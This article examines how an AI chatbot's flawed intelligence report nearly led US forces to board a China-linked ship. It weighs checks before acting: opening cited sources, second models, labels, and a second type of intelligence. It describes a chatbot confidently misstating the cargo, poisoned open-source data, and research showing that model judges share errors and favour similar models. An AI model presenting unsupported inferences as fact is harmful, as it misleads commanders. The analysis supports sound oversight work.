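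News coverage of the ship is an example of one source looking like many. About ten outlets retold CNN's story, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Engadget in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, but they all relied on the same four anonymous people. CNN's sources described components for a nuclear weapons programme, which became "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline.

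Intelligence analysts can later use a false report as evidence for its own claims. If a copy of the ship report remains in a database, another analyst's chatbot may retrieve it months later and cite it as an official finding. To prevent that, the military would have to mark every copy as withdrawn, along with every later report that cited it. It can find those later reports only if they record where their claims came from.

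An adversary could exploit the same weakness. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that forged documents and synthetic images can corrupt the data behind military AI, and uses the false ship report as an example of the risks of mixing secret and open sources. There is no sign that anyone planted false data in this case. But open sources are easier to contaminate, and once a chatbot has merged them with secret intelligence, a reader may trust the whole conclusion as much as the secret part.

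### Whether a second model is an independent check

Asking a second language model is an attractive check because it takes seconds, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this danger "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models reduce the variety of thinking that would let people notice what the models miss.

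In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

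Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike, and models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. If that trend has continued, replacing both models with better ones will reduce the number of errors but leave a larger share of them undetected.

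Suppose a model misidentifies the cargo in 500 of 10,000 reports, and a second, equally accurate model checks them. If their mistakes were unrelated and there were three equally likely wrong answers, the second model would repeat the first one's wrong answer about 8 times. If the second model instead erred on half of those 500 reports (a figure invented for this example) and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those 250 cases, it would confirm 150 false reports.

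It would still contradict the other 350, which is worth a few seconds. The danger is that people may trust agreement too much. In this example, agreement between the models lowers the chance of an error from 5% to about 1.6%, but an officer who assumed that the models were independent would estimate it at about 0.1%.

The second model should get the original manifest and identify the material without access to the first model's answer. If it gets only the finished report, it can check whether the text is coherent, but not whether the claim matches the manifest.

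Using more models will not help if the manifest itself is false. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, distinguishes bad data from hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false. He expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations eventually, but says bad data will always be a problem. He thinks trained people are the best way to detect it.

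### Whether the cited source supports the claim

A chatbot's output is easier to check when it cites sources, but only if someone opens them. Wu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and compared statements with their cited sources, about 58,000 pairs in all. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers. Even when OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements had no support in the cited source.

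Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a simpler test of provenance in March 2025. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, often without expressing doubt.

Both studies used models that are now old. The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models are less likely to invent results, though they still make errors. The Pentagon has not published comparable figures for its own tools, which search classified databases that outside researchers cannot test. The studies' percentages should not be applied to those tools. The studies do show that a citation can look correct without supporting the sentence it is attached to.

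Software can confirm almost instantly that a cited document exists. Another model can compare the document with the claim, though the two models may make the same errors, as described above. A person can make this comparison for one decisive claim in a few minutes. In the ship's case, the checker would have needed to find the line in the manifest and ask someone who knows the material what it is for.

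### Which checks fit before a boarding

A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers less than 4 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so the US military could usually have made a short check and still intercepted it. The times below are rough estimates for one report, since nobody has published measurements.

| Check | Time | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the one decisive source | 2–5 minutes if the report links to it; perhaps hours if not | An invented or misread cargo | A false manifest |
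| Ask for evidence against the claim | 1–2 minutes, plus reading | A one-sided search | Anything missing from the database |
| Label what AI contributed | Seconds | An inference that looks like a fact | Whether the inference is right |
| Ask a second model | Seconds to a minute | Mistakes the two models do not share | Shared mistakes and false data |
| Require a second type of intelligence | Minutes if already collected; otherwise hours or days | An error in one source | An error made while combining the sources |

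Opening the decisive source is the best first step because it checks the disputed point directly. That would probably have been enough here if the chatbot had misread a line in the manifest. The reader may need an expert's help, since someone who does not recognise the material could accept the chatbot's explanation of it.

Asking for evidence against the claim corrects the mistake in Moore's example, but a system that can find 15,000 items in favour may also find thousands against, so comparing the totals would be pointless. It is better to ask for the strongest item on each side, with its original source, and then look for an innocent explanation. For the ship, that might be a civilian buyer who regularly imports the same material.

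A label may protect the readers who most need it, those who never saw the chat. As with the medical summaries, people may question a plain description less than they would question advice. But a general label such as "produced with AI" will soon become useless, because commanders will learn to ignore it if most reports carry it. Some apparently did the same with the warnings about old data before Minab. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. A label on a specific sentence, showing that the sentence is based only on a model's inference, would be much harder to ignore.

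The false ship report might have met a requirement for a second type of intelligence, because the chatbot had already combined open sources with signals intelligence. Such a rule works only if each source supports the disputed claim on its own, before any software combines them. If the manifest lists an ambiguous material and an intercept shows only where the ship is going, neither shows that the cargo is nuclear.

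The second source also has to provide evidence about the cargo, which radar can't do. The supplier's invoice, photographs of the loading or an informant at the port would be more useful, provided that their information doesn't come from the same manifest. An inspection at the next port would be more reliable, though it could take days and need another government's consent.

While they waited, commanders could take reversible steps, such as getting the boarding team ready, but refuse to order the boarding until a named person had opened the decisive source and confirmed what it showed. In spring 2026, someone looked at the basis of the report in time, but only after the aircraft had taken off.
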